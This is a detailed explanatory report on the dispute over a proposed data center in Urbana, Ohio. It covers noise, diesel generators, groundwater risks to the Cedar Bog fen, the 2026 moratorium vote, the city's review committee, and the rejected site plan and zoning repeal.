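CyrusOne replied that it would use low-noise fans, sound-reducing enclosures and exhaust silencers, set the equipment back from property lines, and add acoustic barriers where needed. Before construction, consultants would estimate the noise at the edge of the site to make sure it met local rules. These are sensible measures, but the company gave no decibel figure, and a site that meets the rules may still produce a hum. Noise limits often use a scale called A-weighting, which gives low frequencies less weight because people hear them less well,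 as Fairfax County's *Noise Report* explains. A deep hum can therefore bother neighbors more than its measured level would suggest.

The backup generators would burn diesel. CyrusOne said they would run only for testing and in rare emergencies, would have modern emission controls, and were comparable to those at hospitals and schools. That comparison may be fair for a single generator, but CyrusOne did not say how many it would install. In nearby Springfield, a data center with 3 generators plans to add 16 more in the first phase of an expansion, according to the City of Springfield. The new ones will run briefly every two weeks for testing. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and fine particles, within limits set by state permits. If Urbana's data center had needed a similar number, the neighbors' exposure would have depended heavily on how often the operator tested them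 and how many it ran at once.

Light is the easiest of these problems to solve. CyrusOne said it would point all outdoor lights downward and shield them so they would not shine past the property line. Officials can check the direction and shielding on a drawing, and again after dark once the building is open.

### Farmland and property values

The petition argued that once the land became industrial, it could never return to its natural state. CyrusOne said it had chosen the site for its available land, zoning, power and workforce, but its answers to common questions did not address the loss of farmland. Thor called the area "well-suited for infrastructure development".

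Stopping the data center would not necessarily save the fields. The site was still zoned for manufacturing, so a factory or warehouse could be built there instead, probably with more jobs and truck traffic and less demand for electricity.

Neighbors also worried about property values. Connie Flanly of Olde Towne told the council that a data center would "practically ruin the south part of Urbana". CyrusOne did not address property values in its answers, and the petition offered no evidence on the subject. The effect would probably depend on how much noise reached the houses, which nobody could predict confidently until the developers finished the design.

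## Cedar Bog and the groundwater that feeds it

People who lived far from the site also opposed the data center, mostly because of Cedar Bog, a nature preserve to the southwest that depends on cold groundwater. CyrusOne told the council that the building would use very little water, which is possible with the kind of cooling it described. But a large development can also affect groundwater in ways other than pumping, and the company's figure did not cover those effects.

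### The preserve and its wildlife

Despite its name, Cedar Bog is a fen, a wetland that gets most of its water from the ground. *Geology of Cedar Bog Nature Preserve* (Norris, 2023), a visitor guide by the state's geologists, contrasts this with a true bog, whose water is brown, acidic and slow to circulate. The preserve covers about 450 acres. According to Peak of Ohio's *Cedar Bog*, it is what remains of a roughly 7,000-acre wetland that settlers mostly drained for farming.

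The state owns Cedar Bog. In 1942 the bog became the first nature preserve that Ohio bought with state funds, according to Touring Ohio's *Southwest Ohio Tourism*, and it is now a National Natural Landmark. WYSO's *Urbana begins walking back zoning changes that permitted data centers* names the Ohio History Connection, a statewide history organization, as the manager, while WVXU reports that the nonprofit Cedar Bog Association operates the preserve for the state. Both could be true if the association does the daily work under the Ohio History Connection's oversight.

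WYSO puts the preserve about a mile and a half southwest of the data center site, while the association's president, Judy Page, says it is two miles away. Both properties are large, so the distance depends on where one starts measuring.

More than 520 native plant species grow at Cedar Bog, over a quarter of Ohio's total. McCormac (2026), in *Urbana residents fight proposed data center near Cedar Bog*, counted three endangered species among them, nine threatened, and 14 potentially threatened or on a watch list. They include the showy lady's slipper, a large pink and white orchid, and prairie valerian, which has only one other small population in the state. Massasauga rattlesnakes, spotted turtles and elfin skimmer dragonflies live there too. McCormac, a naturalist who opposes the data center, helped develop a method for scoring the quality of Ohio's plant communities. He writes in *Ohio's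 iconic Cedar Bog threatened by proposed data center* (2026) that Cedar Bog's score of 45.4 is the highest he knows of in the state.

Cedar Bog is exceptional, but the popular claim that it has about 40% of Ohio's rare and endangered plant species looks wrong. The figure appears in both WVXU's reporting and the Appalachia Ohio Alliance's *Cedar Run Preserve*. McCormac's three groups total 26 species. If those were 40% of the total, Ohio would have only 65 rare and endangered plant species, which seems far too few for a state with roughly 2,000 native plant species.

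### How groundwater keeps the fen alive

The fen exists because melting glaciers left two layers of gravel, called outwash, at different heights. The higher layer, the Urbana Outwash, lies under much of the city at about 1,045 feet above sea level. The lower layer lies under the preserve at about 960 to 990 feet.

*Geologic Conditions Essential for the Perpetuation of Cedar Bog, Champaign County, Ohio* (Forsyth, 1974) explains how the two gravel layers work together. Rain sinks quickly into the upper gravel and flows slowly south. About a mile northeast of the preserve, the ancient Mad River cut this layer off, so the water drains out of the broken edge into the lower gravel, which already holds water. The added water raises the water table, the level below which the ground is saturated, by 10 to 15 feet. This is just enough for water to reach the surface as springs along the foot of a low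 bank.

Cedar Bog needs its springs to keep flowing. Drainage ditches have already shrunk the wetland by lowering the water table, and Forsyth warned that slightly deeper ditches, or wells, might stop the flow completely.

The water also has to stay cold. Page puts it at a stable 50 to 55 degrees Fahrenheit, close to Urbana's annual average air temperature of 49.3 degrees, because the ground evens out seasonal temperature changes. In July, when the air averages 72.3 degrees, the springs are about 20 degrees cooler. Frederick (1974), in *A Natural History Study of the Vascular Flora of Cedar Bog*, used readings from 1963 to 1969 to show that the preserve was cooler than the land around it and had a shorter frost-free season. These conditions let plants from much farther north survive there after the glaciers retreated.

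Finally, the water has to stay alkaline. About 90% of the pebbles in the local gravel are limestone or similar rock, and the groundwater dissolves some of that rock on its way to the bog. Forsyth noted that the high lime content affects some species as drought would, which helps western prairie plants grow in a wetland.

### Does groundwater flow from the site to the preserve?

It probably does, but no public study has traced water from the data center site to the springs.

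The best evidence is a water table map that Forsyth drew from well records. It shows the upper groundwater flowing to the preserve from the east, from the broken edge of the Urbana Outwash. The data center site is half a mile to a mile beyond that edge, so it probably sits on the gravel that supplies the springs. The Springfield News-Sun also placed the site over the recharge area, where rain soaks in and refills the aquifer.

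Later chemical evidence supports this. The ratio between two isotopes, or forms, of strontium varies from one rock to another, so it can help trace where water has been. *Sr/Sr Ratios in Ground Water in and around Cedar Bog, Ohio* (1993) compared 57 samples of ground and surface water and concluded that the preserve's water most likely came from the area to the northeast. The method could not reliably match the water to a particular layer of gravel, partly because the ratio at a single spot changed over time. On a larger scale, *Ground-Water Contribution from the Silurian/Devonian Carbonate Aquifer to the Mad River Valley* (Sheets and Yost, 1994) used water levels in 80 bedrock wells to show that deeper groundwater also flows toward the valley.

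None of this work specifically examined the 230-acre site. Water in the Urbana Outwash moves south, while the preserve lies southwest of the site, so some of the site's groundwater could miss the springs. Forsyth also quoted two researchers, Robinson and McComas, who thought a deep regional flow supplied part of the preserve's water. Much of Urbana already stands on the same gravel. Opponents have good reason to call the site upstream of Cedar Bog, but nobody knows how much of the fen's water comes from there.

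### Pumping, and the comparison with 12 homes

Madison Sheppard, who manages the preserve, told WYSO that any change in the quality, quantity or temperature of the water "drastically changes the hydrology of Cedar Bog". Page made the same point and added that the damage would be permanent. "There's no redos on this, no remediation," she said. She argued that the association could not risk trusting the developers and waiting to see what happened.

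The developers said little about water in February, when Thor's statement mentioned only "conserving water through efficient systems". At the March 3 council meeting, Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne said the data center would use about as much water each day as 12 homes. The companies' representatives attributed this to closed-loop cooling. McCormac, who was in the audience, wrote that people there greatly distrusted the claim. WYSO reported that Thor later complained of "wildly exaggerated claims about water usage".

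If a home uses about 300 gallons a day, a data center that uses as much water as 12 homes would need about 3,600 gallons a day, or two and a half gallons a minute. The best wells in the Mad River gravel can produce up to 1,000 gallons a minute (Jones, 1995, *Ground Water Pollution Potential of Champaign County, Ohio*), so one of them could supply the data center's daily needs in under four minutes. Pumping so little is very unlikely to measurably lower the water table a mile and a half away.

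The figure is also realistic for some designs. Oracle (2026) says the closed-loop system at its Project Jupiter data centers will need at most about 1,000 gallons a year in top-ups. At that rate, nearly all of Urbana's 3,600 gallons a day would be left for uses such as restrooms and cleaning.

But a "closed loop" does not guarantee such a low figure. The loop carries heat away from the servers, but the operator still has to get it out of the building. Fans and chillers can do this without using up water. Other systems evaporate water, either all the time or, in the hybrid designs that the City of Linn Valley's *Plain-language basics* describes, only on the hottest days. Saving water takes more electricity, as KSL's *Closed-loop cooling systems save water but can be a drain on electricity* explains, so an operator may choose to evaporate some.

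Thor's proposed data center in Augusta Township, Michigan, which also has a $1 billion price, could use 1 million gallons of water a day, according to an MLive report cited by Michigan Public (2026). That is about 280 times O'Grady's figure for Urbana. The two projects may differ in size and cooling, so the gap does not show that he was wrong, but it does show why residents wanted more than a spoken estimate.

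McCormac wrote that the Urbana data center would take "LOTS of water" directly from the aquifer that feeds the preserve. He gave no source, and the claim does not fit the building O'Grady described. At the March 3 meeting, Nathan Johnson, a lawyer for the Ohio Environmental Council Action Fund, asked where the water would come from and whether the same source fed Cedar Bog. In his testimony, *Potential Impacts to Cedar Bog National Natural Landmark* (Johnson, 2026), he also asked how much water the project would withdraw each day and where its wastewater would go. Buying water from the city would not necessarily protect the fen, because city wells can draw on the same aquifer as private ones.

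A city can turn an estimate of water use into a binding limit. Joliet, Illinois, planned to cap a closed-loop data center's average daily water use in its annexation agreement, according to the city's *Joliet Technology Center Water and Sanitary Sewer Service*. Urbana had annexed its site almost a year before O'Grady gave his estimate, so it could no longer make annexation conditional on a cap.

In June 2026 the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which wants to keep tax breaks for data centers, released research showing that the Miami Valley has enough water for the industry's growth through 2030, according to *Ohio Chamber report says there's enough water for data centers* (Martinez-Smiley, 2026). That is reassuring for towns that need drinking water, but Cedar Bog's springs could fail after a small drop in the water table, even if the aquifer still held plenty for everyone else.

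### Rain that lands on a roof

Some of the rain that falls on a field soaks into the ground, but the proposed building's roof would block it. That lost groundwater could matter more than the water the building's occupants use.

Here is another illustration. A 460,000-square-foot roof under about 40 inches of rain a year sheds about 11.5 million gallons, or about 31,000 gallons a day. (Urbana's actual average was 38.39 inches from 1961 to 1990, which would make the total about 11 million.)

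Only part of that rain would have reached the aquifer anyway, because crops and evaporation take much of it and some runs off the surface. The amount left depends on the soil, the slope, the depth of the water table and the material above it. Jones gives a statewide average of about 6 inches a year. For outwash in Champaign County, the amount ranges from 2 to 4 inches where clay-rich glacial soil covers the gravel to more than 10 where the ground is sandy and the water table is shallow.

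At a recharge rate of 6 inches a year, the land under the roof would have supplied the aquifer with about 4,700 gallons a day, and at 10 inches about 7,900. Both amounts exceed the 3,600 gallons a day used by 12 homes. So if the drains carried all the rain away, the roof could reduce the aquifer's supply by more than the people and machines in the building would use.

Even so, the loss would be small compared with the aquifer. The roof would cover ten and a half acres, less than 2% of a square mile. Roads and parking would add to that, and a bigger campus would add much more. For the 2 million square feet in Thor's later settlement offer, all single-story, the loss at 10 inches a year would be about 34,000 gallons a day.

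Engineers can return much of this water to the gravel by draining it into shallow basins or planted ditches, where it sinks in instead of running into a stream. More water might even reach the gravel than when the site was a field, because crops would no longer take up some of it. The main concern would then be any pollutants the water picked up on the way.

### Warm runoff, salt and spills

Forsyth asked people to keep sun-warmed surface water, salt and mud out of the preserve. She wrote soon after a fight over a highway bypass. Page recalled that fight when she asked supporters to oppose the data center. A data center has less traffic than a highway, but it also has large paved surfaces that heat up in summer and need clearing in winter.

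Warm runoff would be most dangerous if a ditch or stream carried it straight to the fen. If it soaked into the ground near the building, it could lose its heat while passing through a mile or more of cool gravel. Road salt is harder to deal with because it dissolves and travels with the water. A drainage basin that solved the temperature problem could therefore put more salt into the aquifer, unless the operator used less salt or kept road runoff separate from the cleaner roof runoff.

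The existing farm fields can also pollute groundwater. The Miami Conservancy District's *Groundwater Quality Survey and Contaminant Trends Study* (2024) found signs of farming and industry in the groundwater of the Great Miami watershed, which includes the Mad River. Some samples exceeded drinking water standards. Replacing crops with a data center could reduce fertilizer in the groundwater below the site while adding other pollutants.

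Diesel is probably the most serious of these. Without knowing the number of backup generators, nobody outside CyrusOne could estimate how much fuel the site would hold. Spills can sink easily through the local gravel. Jones scored the vulnerability of groundwater across the county with an index that combines seven factors, such as depth to water and soil type. Scores in the county ranged from 60 to 204, compared with a typical range of 65 to 223 across the United States, so the most exposed places in Champaign County are near the top of the national range. The index gives planners a first approximation, and Jones stressed that it cannot replace a site investigation.

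Coolant could leak too. It usually contains additives that protect pipes from corrosion, freezing and bacteria, and some of these would be harmful in a wetland. In *The Closed Loop Cooling Chemistry Problem*, a blog post about Arizona, Sonoran Think Tank argues that closed loops are not completely sealed in practice. The post is weak evidence about Urbana, but some leaks are reasonable to expect in a large plumbing system. Much of the pipework would be indoors, where a floor and drains can catch a leak. Double-walled tanks, barriers around them and leak alarms offer similar protection for fuel.

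Page said that any slip or contamination "would be it for us". That probably overstates the danger of a small spill a mile and a half away, since groundwater moves slowly and a crew could clean up a leak that it found quickly. Her warning is more plausible for a leak that nobody noticed, which might take years to reach the springs. By then, a lot more polluted water could be on its way.

### Water during construction

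O'Grady's comparison was about daily use, so it probably left out the water needed to build the data center and fill its cooling system. Oracle expects a one-time fill of about 2.5 million gallons for each of its four buildings at Project Jupiter, spread over two to three years. If Urbana's building needed the same amount, the fill would equal nearly two years of water use by 12 homes. Oracle's buildings may be a different size, so this gives only a rough idea of scale.

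The developers could easily manage a fill of that kind by spreading it over many months or bringing in water from elsewhere. Digging could be more of a problem. When a foundation reaches below the water table, builders usually pump out groundwater to keep the hole dry, which lowers the water table nearby for as long as the pumps run. Whether Urbana's builders would have had to do this would have depended on the depth of the foundations and the height of the water table. Storms also wash away bare soil easily, which could send mud toward the preserve if a ditch connected it to the site.

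### What a proper study would measure

A useful study would start by determining which way the groundwater flows and how fast. Hydrologists would install monitoring wells on the site, at the preserve and in between, and compare their water levels. They would also pump a test well and measure how far the drop in water levels spread. They would record the springs' flow, temperature, acidity and dissolved minerals, ideally for at least a full year, so they could later tell seasonal changes from damage. They would then need the developers' plans for water, drainage, fuel and excavation to model how the building would affect the groundwater.

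This kind of study is not unusual. *Hydrogeology of the White Pine Bog Nature Preserve* describes how researchers installed 14 narrow measuring wells and two stream gauges at another Ohio preserve in 2003. The village of Sugar Grove, Illinois, hired the state's water survey to model the effect of a possible data center on its aquifer. Hadley, Cullen and Abrams (2022) reported in *Sandstone Aquifer Water Supply Summary for Sugar Grove, IL* that the extra demand could make some of the village's wells less productive.

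In Urbana, Johnson asked the council not to approve anything until such work had shown that Cedar Bog would be safe. Page said in March 2026 that the association would commission studies and consult water officials during the moratorium, and the city gave the preserve a seat on its review committee. Peak of Ohio later reported that the preserve's staff were still pushing for research. There is no public sign that anyone has hired hydrologists to do it.

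## The moratorium and the meeting of March 3, 2026

On February 17, 2026, the Urbana City Council voted 5-2 to take a proposed 12-month moratorium on new data centers off its agenda. On March 3, it passed a 12-month moratorium 6-1. Thor's project had hardly changed between the two votes, but far more people were asking the council to stop it.

### The February 17 vote

Council members were already discussing a pause in early February. They said it could improve communication and help them make better-informed decisions, and law director Mark Feinstein agreed to draft a moratorium for their next meeting, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council mulls moratorium for potential data center*. The proposed one-year moratorium would have stopped anyone from opening a data center or converting a building into one. Officials would have used the time to study state regulations and the effects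 on infrastructure, utilities, property values and the environment.

The council heard the details of the project at its next meeting, on February 17. The developers said the data center would use about as much water as a standard office building, and they offered to commit to decibel limits in a Community Reinvestment Area agreement, Peak of Ohio reported. The city would have had to give the project a tax break to get those limits in writing. Some of the roughly 50 residents at the meeting doubted that anyone would enforce the developers' commitments. Several said they supported economic growth but weren't sure that a data center fit Urbana's long-term plans.

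Only Amy Jumper and Cledis Scott voted to keep the moratorium on the agenda, according to Page, the Cedar Bog Association's president. The other five members' reasons are not on record. Thor's engineers had filed a site plan four days earlier, so some members may have been wary of changing the rules during an application, but this is a guess.

The council removed the moratorium from its agenda without voting on the measure itself, though Peak of Ohio later wrote that members had voted it down. The lack of a vote probably made the moratorium easier to bring back, because there was no formal defeat to reverse.

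### Two weeks of opposition

The county commissioners held a public meeting on February 19 at residents' request. People from Cedar Bog and the Vancrest senior care home attended. Erin Patton, an Urbana business owner, started the Facebook group "Champaign County Ohio Against Data Centers". Other opponents set up a website, and a petition against the project went online on February 20.

Page asked the association's supporters to email council members and told them where to find the addresses. She wanted the five members who had voted to drop the moratorium to rescind their votes. She also invited friends of the preserve from elsewhere in Ohio, the rest of the country and abroad to speak up.

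On February 23, so many people attended a meeting of the city's planning commission that some had to stand in the hallway. Stephanie Truelove, a council member whom WHIO (2026) also identified as a member of the commission, said the data center was not on the agenda. Some residents had come because they recognized the name of a property owner on the agenda who had already sold land to the project's developers. Summer Woodburn, who made that connection, lived about a mile from the site and had moved from Florida with her family to live on a farm.

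The crowd's suspicion is understandable because few people had noticed the April 2025 ordinances. Residents were now reading agendas closely enough to turn out after seeing a landowner's name on one. Three days later the city published its timeline of past votes but took no position in it on whether to pause the project.

#### How many people signed?

The petition called for more than a pause, closing with the line "No Data Centers in Urbana, Ohio". It also called for independent analysis and full disclosure of tax incentives, infrastructure commitments and environmental studies.

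Reported signature counts vary widely, probably because there were two petitions. WVXU reported more than 4,000 online signatures by the March 3 meeting, while Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project* reported nearly 8,000. On March 6, McCormac (2026), in *Cedar Bog update*, reported 4,558 signatures on one petition and several thousand on a similar one. Together they could easily have reached 8,000, though anyone who signed both would be counted twice. The petition addressed to Urbana's officials, *no data centers in champaign county ohio*, has since reached at least 6,194 signatures.

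Even the lower figures are large for a city of roughly 11,000 people, but they don't show how many Urbana residents opposed the data center. The petition described its signers as business owners, city and county residents, and "individuals who love this area", which could include almost anyone. McCormac, whose nature column runs in the Columbus Dispatch, also shared one of the petitions with readers of his blog. Turnout at meetings is better evidence of local feeling, since people had to give up an evening to attend.

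#### The moratorium returns to the agenda

Sometime after February 17, council members pushed to reconsider the moratorium, and Feinstein used his authority as law director to put it back on the agenda. He seems to have done so because the council wanted another vote. Peak of Ohio did not say which members had pushed for reconsideration.

Patton told the Springfield News-Sun that residents had waited five weeks for a resolution and that the wait had left many of them anxious. By her count, the wait began in late January, before the council had heard the details of the project.

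### Inside the community center

The council usually met on Main Street, but it moved the March 3 meeting to the Champaign County Community Center, on the same highway as the data center site, where the auditorium seats 200. McCormac, who attended, first estimated the crowd at about 400 and later at 300 to 400. The overflow filled the adjoining rooms and corridors, and some people held signs that read "Vote yes for moratorium".

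#### What the companies told the council

Thor's representatives said they began evaluating the site in mid-2025 for a data center or some other industrial use. According to Peak of Ohio's summary of their remarks, they had "high-level confidence" by the end of that year that a data center could run there with little or no impact on the community.

By November 2025, Thor had bought about 130 acres for a little over $5 million while it was still deciding whether the site would work. That is not unusual for a developer, and the land would have kept some value for a factory or warehouse. But the representatives expressed confidence without presenting studies that residents could check.

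The dates also seem to conflict with Thor's claim in June 2026 that it had worked with city officials for more than a year, though both could be true if the work began in May or early June 2025. In March, Thor had reason to show that it came to Urbana after the council changed the zoning.

Raj Vohra, Thor's head of investments, said the company hoped a moratorium would be unnecessary because it had "followed the process in place" and complied with the existing zoning. The people at the meeting, however, objected to the process as well as the building.

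Chris O'Grady of CyrusOne repeated the companies' assurances on water and electric bills and promised that his team would meet neighbors and other local people in the coming weeks. Council members asked why the companies had not come forward until the community was worried. They also asked what the developers would do if the moratorium passed, and the developers did not say.

The companies probably offered to meet the neighbors too late. Such an offer is more persuasive before a developer buys the land than on the night of a vote to stop the project. It also did not help that, according to McCormac, their representatives left before everyone had spoken.

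#### A vote before the speeches

The council moved to vote before it heard from residents. Jumper spoke in favor of the moratorium. "Our responsibility isn't about moving quickly, it's about doing what's right," she said, and she argued that residents had trusted the council to lead carefully. She argued for taking time and did not claim that the data center would be harmful, which probably made the moratorium easier to support for members who were undecided about the project.

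The moratorium passed, and the audience applauded. More than 30 people then spoke, with five minutes each. The youngest was 13 and the oldest 91. McCormac wrote that nobody spoke for the data center and that most speakers mentioned Cedar Bog. The meeting lasted about three hours.

The speeches cannot have changed the vote because they came after it. Members had made up their minds during the previous two weeks, or when they saw the crowd. The speakers were also not a balanced sample of opinion in Urbana, because someone who favored the project had little reason to speak in front of several hundred opponents after the vote.

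Some speakers wanted a different kind of pause. Nathan Johnson, the environmental lawyer, wanted one that would last until the city knew Cedar Bog was safe, while the council's would end after a year whether or not anyone had done the research. Johnson also wanted the city to wait for a proposed state commission on data centers. The bill to create it, House Bill 646, had passed a committee of the Ohio House that week, and Urbana's state representative, Tim Barhorst, was a co-sponsor.

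### Who voted no, and who changed sides

McCormac names Audra Bean as the only member to vote no. She is married to Mayor Bill Bean, whom McCormac calls a major advocate of the data center. She gave no reason for her vote in the published accounts of the meeting, so it is unclear whether her marriage influenced it. The mayor himself did not publicly oppose the moratorium. He said it would give everyone time to evaluate the project and would be a good "learning experience".

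If McCormac and Page are both right, four of the seven members who voted changed sides between February and March. Jumper and Scott supported the moratorium both times, and Bean opposed it both times. The four who switched would include Truelove, Patrick Thackery and Mary Collier, all of whom the petition page lists as council members.

Their reasons are harder to establish. Truelove replied on the petition page, "I have every intention to support my constituents." This suggests that public pressure changed at least one vote, although her reply did not mention the moratorium. Some members may have changed their minds because they learned more about the project or realized how little they knew. A temporary pause also carried less political risk than a final decision either way, since a member could vote for it without permanently rejecting the tax revenue.

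WHIO (2026), citing a social media post, incorrectly reported the vote as 7-1. That would require eight votes, and the council has only seven. Peak of Ohio, WVXU, the Springfield News-Sun and McCormac all reported 6-1. McCormac wrote that seven of the eight council members were present, but he may have been counting the council president, Dwight Paul, as the eighth.

### What the moratorium stopped

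The resolution stopped new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet anywhere in the city for one year. It exempted existing facilities, Peak of Ohio reported. The proposed building was roughly 460,000 square feet.

The size limit was new for Urbana, whose April 2025 definition had none. The number may come from a common rule of thumb, cited in McCormac's column, that "hyperscale" data centers, the kind large technology companies use, typically exceed 10,000 square feet. Floor area is easy for officials to check on a drawing, but it is a crude measure of impact because a small building packed with powerful servers could draw more power than a larger one with older equipment.

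#### The emergency procedure

The moratorium was to take effect as soon as the mayor signed it. Peak of Ohio later described it as an emergency measure, which explains why it would take effect so quickly.

An Ohio city council normally reads a measure at three separate meetings before it votes, and many measures then take effect only after another 30 days. An emergency measure skips the 30-day wait, and the council can vote separately to skip the extra readings. Under the state's general law, declaring an emergency takes two-thirds of the members, or five on a council of seven, and skipping readings takes three-quarters, or six. A city with its own charter, like Urbana, can set different thresholds. If Urbana's match the state's, the council had exactly enough votes to adopt the moratorium that night.

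The council used the emergency procedure because a site plan was already on file, and Thor could have sought approval under the existing rules during a wait of a month or more. The council paused data centers in one evening, although it had taken three readings and a public hearing to allow them. Thor later challenged the moratorium in court.

#### When it ends

The one-year moratorium runs to early March 2027 unless the council ends it sooner or extends it. In the meantime, the city was to study water, electricity, noise, the environment and property values, review its rules, and decide whether it needed new ones.

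As described, the moratorium did not require the city to reach a conclusion before the year ended. Peak of Ohio reported that night that the project could still go ahead after a year unless the council voted it down. Among the opponents, Patton said the next step was to find out whether officials could undo the zoning. Sharlon Conrad of Vancrest told the Springfield News-Sun that everyone could now "take a deep breath" and regroup for the "next plan of attack".

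### The review committee

Around the time of the vote, Urbana's Office of Administration announced an "oversight committee" to gather information about a possible data center. Spencer Mitchell, the city's director of administration, said in *City of Urbana forms data center oversight committee* that the members would include residents and representatives of the county commissioners' office, the schools, city staff, the council and the Cedar Bog preserve.

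The council soon took over the committee. On March 17 it approved the committee's creation, and Vancrest joined the list of groups to be given a place. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council to lead in formation of a data center committee* reports that people had urged the council to lead the organizing. The change probably helped the committee's credibility, because residents might not have trusted a study run by the mayor's administration, which had spent weeks defending how the city handled the site.

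WYSO dates the council's approval to April, probably because the process took several steps. The council approved the idea on March 17 and settled the framework at a special meeting on March 31, and the committee's first meeting was due on April 13.

#### What the committee was supposed to do

Under the March 31 framework, the committee was to study water supply and pressure, the electrical grid, the environment, roads and other infrastructure, traffic, construction, public safety, farming, jobs, the city's finances and national security. It was also to review the moratorium. Each member would take one area, research comparable projects and present the results to the group, which would send the council periodic reports, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council sets framework for committee to study data center impact*.

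The council wanted "apples-to-apples" comparisons, especially with data centers that used similar cooling systems and amounts of water. This was a sensible way to answer some of the questions, since a committee of residents and officials could call another town and ask how much tax its data center paid, how many people worked there, and whether the neighbors complained about noise.

The method was much weaker for Cedar Bog, because a data center elsewhere would not show how groundwater moves under Urbana. The committee also needed to know what Thor and CyrusOne meant to build, or it might choose the wrong project for comparison. At the end of March, the final design, power capacity and user were still unknown.

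#### What came of it

The committee had begun work by April 21, when the council discussed the mission statement it had adopted. The statement called for a "thorough, factually grounded, and balanced study" of impacts and benefits. It also asked the committee to recommend "specific, measurable standards" that any data center in Urbana would have to meet, Peak of Ohio reported.

The city could have used such standards to address some of the main complaints about the companies' promises, for example by capping daily water use or the noise level at the property line. These limits would have been better placed in the zoning code than in a tax agreement, because zoning limits would have applied to every data center, whether or not its developer wanted a tax break.

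But the mission statement assumed that Urbana might still allow data centers. At the same April 21 meeting, the council voted unanimously to begin repealing the zoning provision that permitted them. The council had set up the committee to give itself a factual basis for its decisions, but it started on the biggest one only eight days after the committee's first scheduled meeting, far too soon for the committee to have researched ten or so subjects.

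There was a reasonable case for doing so. The repeal would take months, and the committee could have reported in that time. If the committee had come out in favor of data centers, the council could have stopped the repeal or allowed them later under strict standards. Leaving the old rule in place was also risky, because the moratorium would eventually run out.

Local coverage of the committee's formation named the groups that would take part but not the individual members. By early December 2026, local news had reported no findings or recommended standards from the committee. It may have kept meeting without attracting attention, or it may have lost its purpose once the council finished the repeal in June.

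## The rejected site plan and the repeal of the zoning

Thor's engineers filed a site plan with the city on February 13, 2026, before the council passed its moratorium on March 3. If the city had accepted the application, the planning commission would have had to rule on it within a few months. But city staff found the application incomplete, so the commission never considered it. That spring, Thor appealed and lost, and the council began removing data centers from the list of permitted uses in the M-1 district.

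### How a site plan is supposed to move

Under the *Urbana City Zoning Code*, a developer files a site plan with the zoning inspector, who enforces the code. Once the application is complete, the inspector sends it to the planning commission. The commission then has 30 days to approve it, approve it with changes or reject it, and can vote to give itself up to 60 more days. It does not have to notify the public or hold a hearing.

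A complete application consists mostly of drawings. They must show the slope of the land before and after construction, and the use, size and height of every building. They must also show driveways, parking, drainage, lighting, fences, signs, and the sizes of the water and sewer pipes. The developer has to include a schedule of phases. The commission can ask for anything else it needs to check the plan against the code.

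The building count and phase schedule would have helped settle whether Thor planned the single building the council had heard about or a larger campus. But the list does not cover electricity demand, daily water use or equipment noise. The commission's review guidelines mostly cover layout and appearance. For example, buildings should be in scale with those within 300 feet, which might not have been hard next to the Rittal factory. They should also avoid "long, unbroken building facades", which is harder for a building that looks like a warehouse.

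Data centers were still a permitted use in the M-1 district, so the commission could have demanded changes to Thor's layout but would have struggled to refuse the project just because residents did not want a data center. Whether the application was complete therefore mattered a great deal.

### An application filed early

Choice One Engineering filed the application for Thor on a Friday. Peak of Ohio reported that, according to city officials, a Choice One representative told them the same day that the application was not ready and that the firm had filed it on instructions from the applicant's lawyers.

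The lawyers were probably worried about timing. The council was due to consider a moratorium the following Tuesday, and a developer with an application on file can argue that the old rules still apply to it. Filing an incomplete application in February might have seemed safer than waiting until March to file a complete one.

The engineer's remark hurts Thor's case, but the only account of it comes from the city. It also does not prove that anything was missing, since an engineer might call a plan unready even if it met the code's minimum requirements. Peak of Ohio did not report which items the staff found missing, or any reply from Thor to the remark. Thor and its fellow applicants argued that the staff's finding was improper and asked the city to accept the application and send it to the planning commission.

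City officials also said the project might need approval as a major subdivision instead. Subdivision rules generally cover dividing land into lots and laying out new streets, so the proposed loop road may have prompted this, but that is a guess. If the officials were right, the site plan was the wrong application regardless of its contents.

The exact date of the staff's finding is unclear. The code allows 30 days for an appeal, and the applicants appealed on March 20. If they met the deadline, the finding came no earlier than February 18, the day after the council took the first proposed moratorium off its agenda.

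On February 26, the City of Urbana told residents that it had not received a completed site plan or "any other documents reflecting the developer's plan". The first claim fits the staff's finding. The second is hard to reconcile with the application that engineers had filed 13 days earlier, unless the city counted an application it had turned away as never received. The city would have been more open if it had said that Thor had filed an application and that staff considered it incomplete.

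A developer can usually fix an incomplete application by adding what is missing and filing again, but the moratorium prevented Thor from refiling for a year. Thor's best chance of getting a hearing from the planning commission was now to show that the February application had been complete.

### The appeals board's decision

The zoning appeals board heard the case in April, about two months after the filing. Nobody appealed until March 20, so the February date WYSO gives for the board's decision cannot be right.

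At the start of the hearing, the applicants' lawyer asked the board to wait until May 11. He said his clients had not received proper notice and needed more time to prepare. He also objected that the board did not have its full membership. City officials answered that they had mailed notices to the property owners listed on the county auditor's website and published notices in local newspapers. Several neighbors at the hearing confirmed that theirs had arrived, though this does not show that the applicants received one. The board unanimously refused to wait.

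The lawyer had a point about the membership, because the code requires four of the board's five members to agree before it can overturn a decision by the zoning inspector, no matter how many attend. With one member missing, Thor would have needed every remaining vote. The absence didn't change the outcome, since all the members who voted sided with the city.

The board also had a good reason not to wait until May 11. The code calls for a hearing within 30 days of an appeal, in this case by April 19, so the hearing would have been about three weeks late. There is no report that the board gave this as its reason.

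The rest of the hearing resembled a trial, according to Peak of Ohio. Lawyers for both sides presented evidence and studies, and members of the public spoke. Officials repeatedly said the board was deciding only whether the application was complete, not whether Urbana should have a data center. The board then voted unanimously to uphold the staff's finding.

Dwight Paul, the council president, explained the decision in a statement. He sits on the board for every zoning appeal, though Thor could reasonably have felt uneasy about his role because the council had just stopped the company's project.

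In a public response, Raj Vohra, Thor's head of digital investments, said the company still wanted to bring economic benefits to Urbana and looked forward to "working closely with the community". He did not discuss the application or the ruling in his statement. Under the code, the board's decision could now be challenged only in court.

### Why the council could not repeal the rule at once

Residents opposed to data centers had spent two months watching the council's agendas for surprises. On April 21, the council unanimously passed a motion that was not on its agenda. It directed Mark Feinstein, the law director, to draft the documents needed to begin repealing the provision that allowed data centers in the M-1 district.

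The council could not complete the repeal that night. Under the zoning code, it can change the rules only after receiving a recommendation from the planning commission. It must first pass a resolution referring the matter to the commission, which has 60 days to respond. The council must then hold a public hearing, announced in a newspaper at least ten days ahead, and vote within 30 days after the hearing. It can reject the commission's recommendation.

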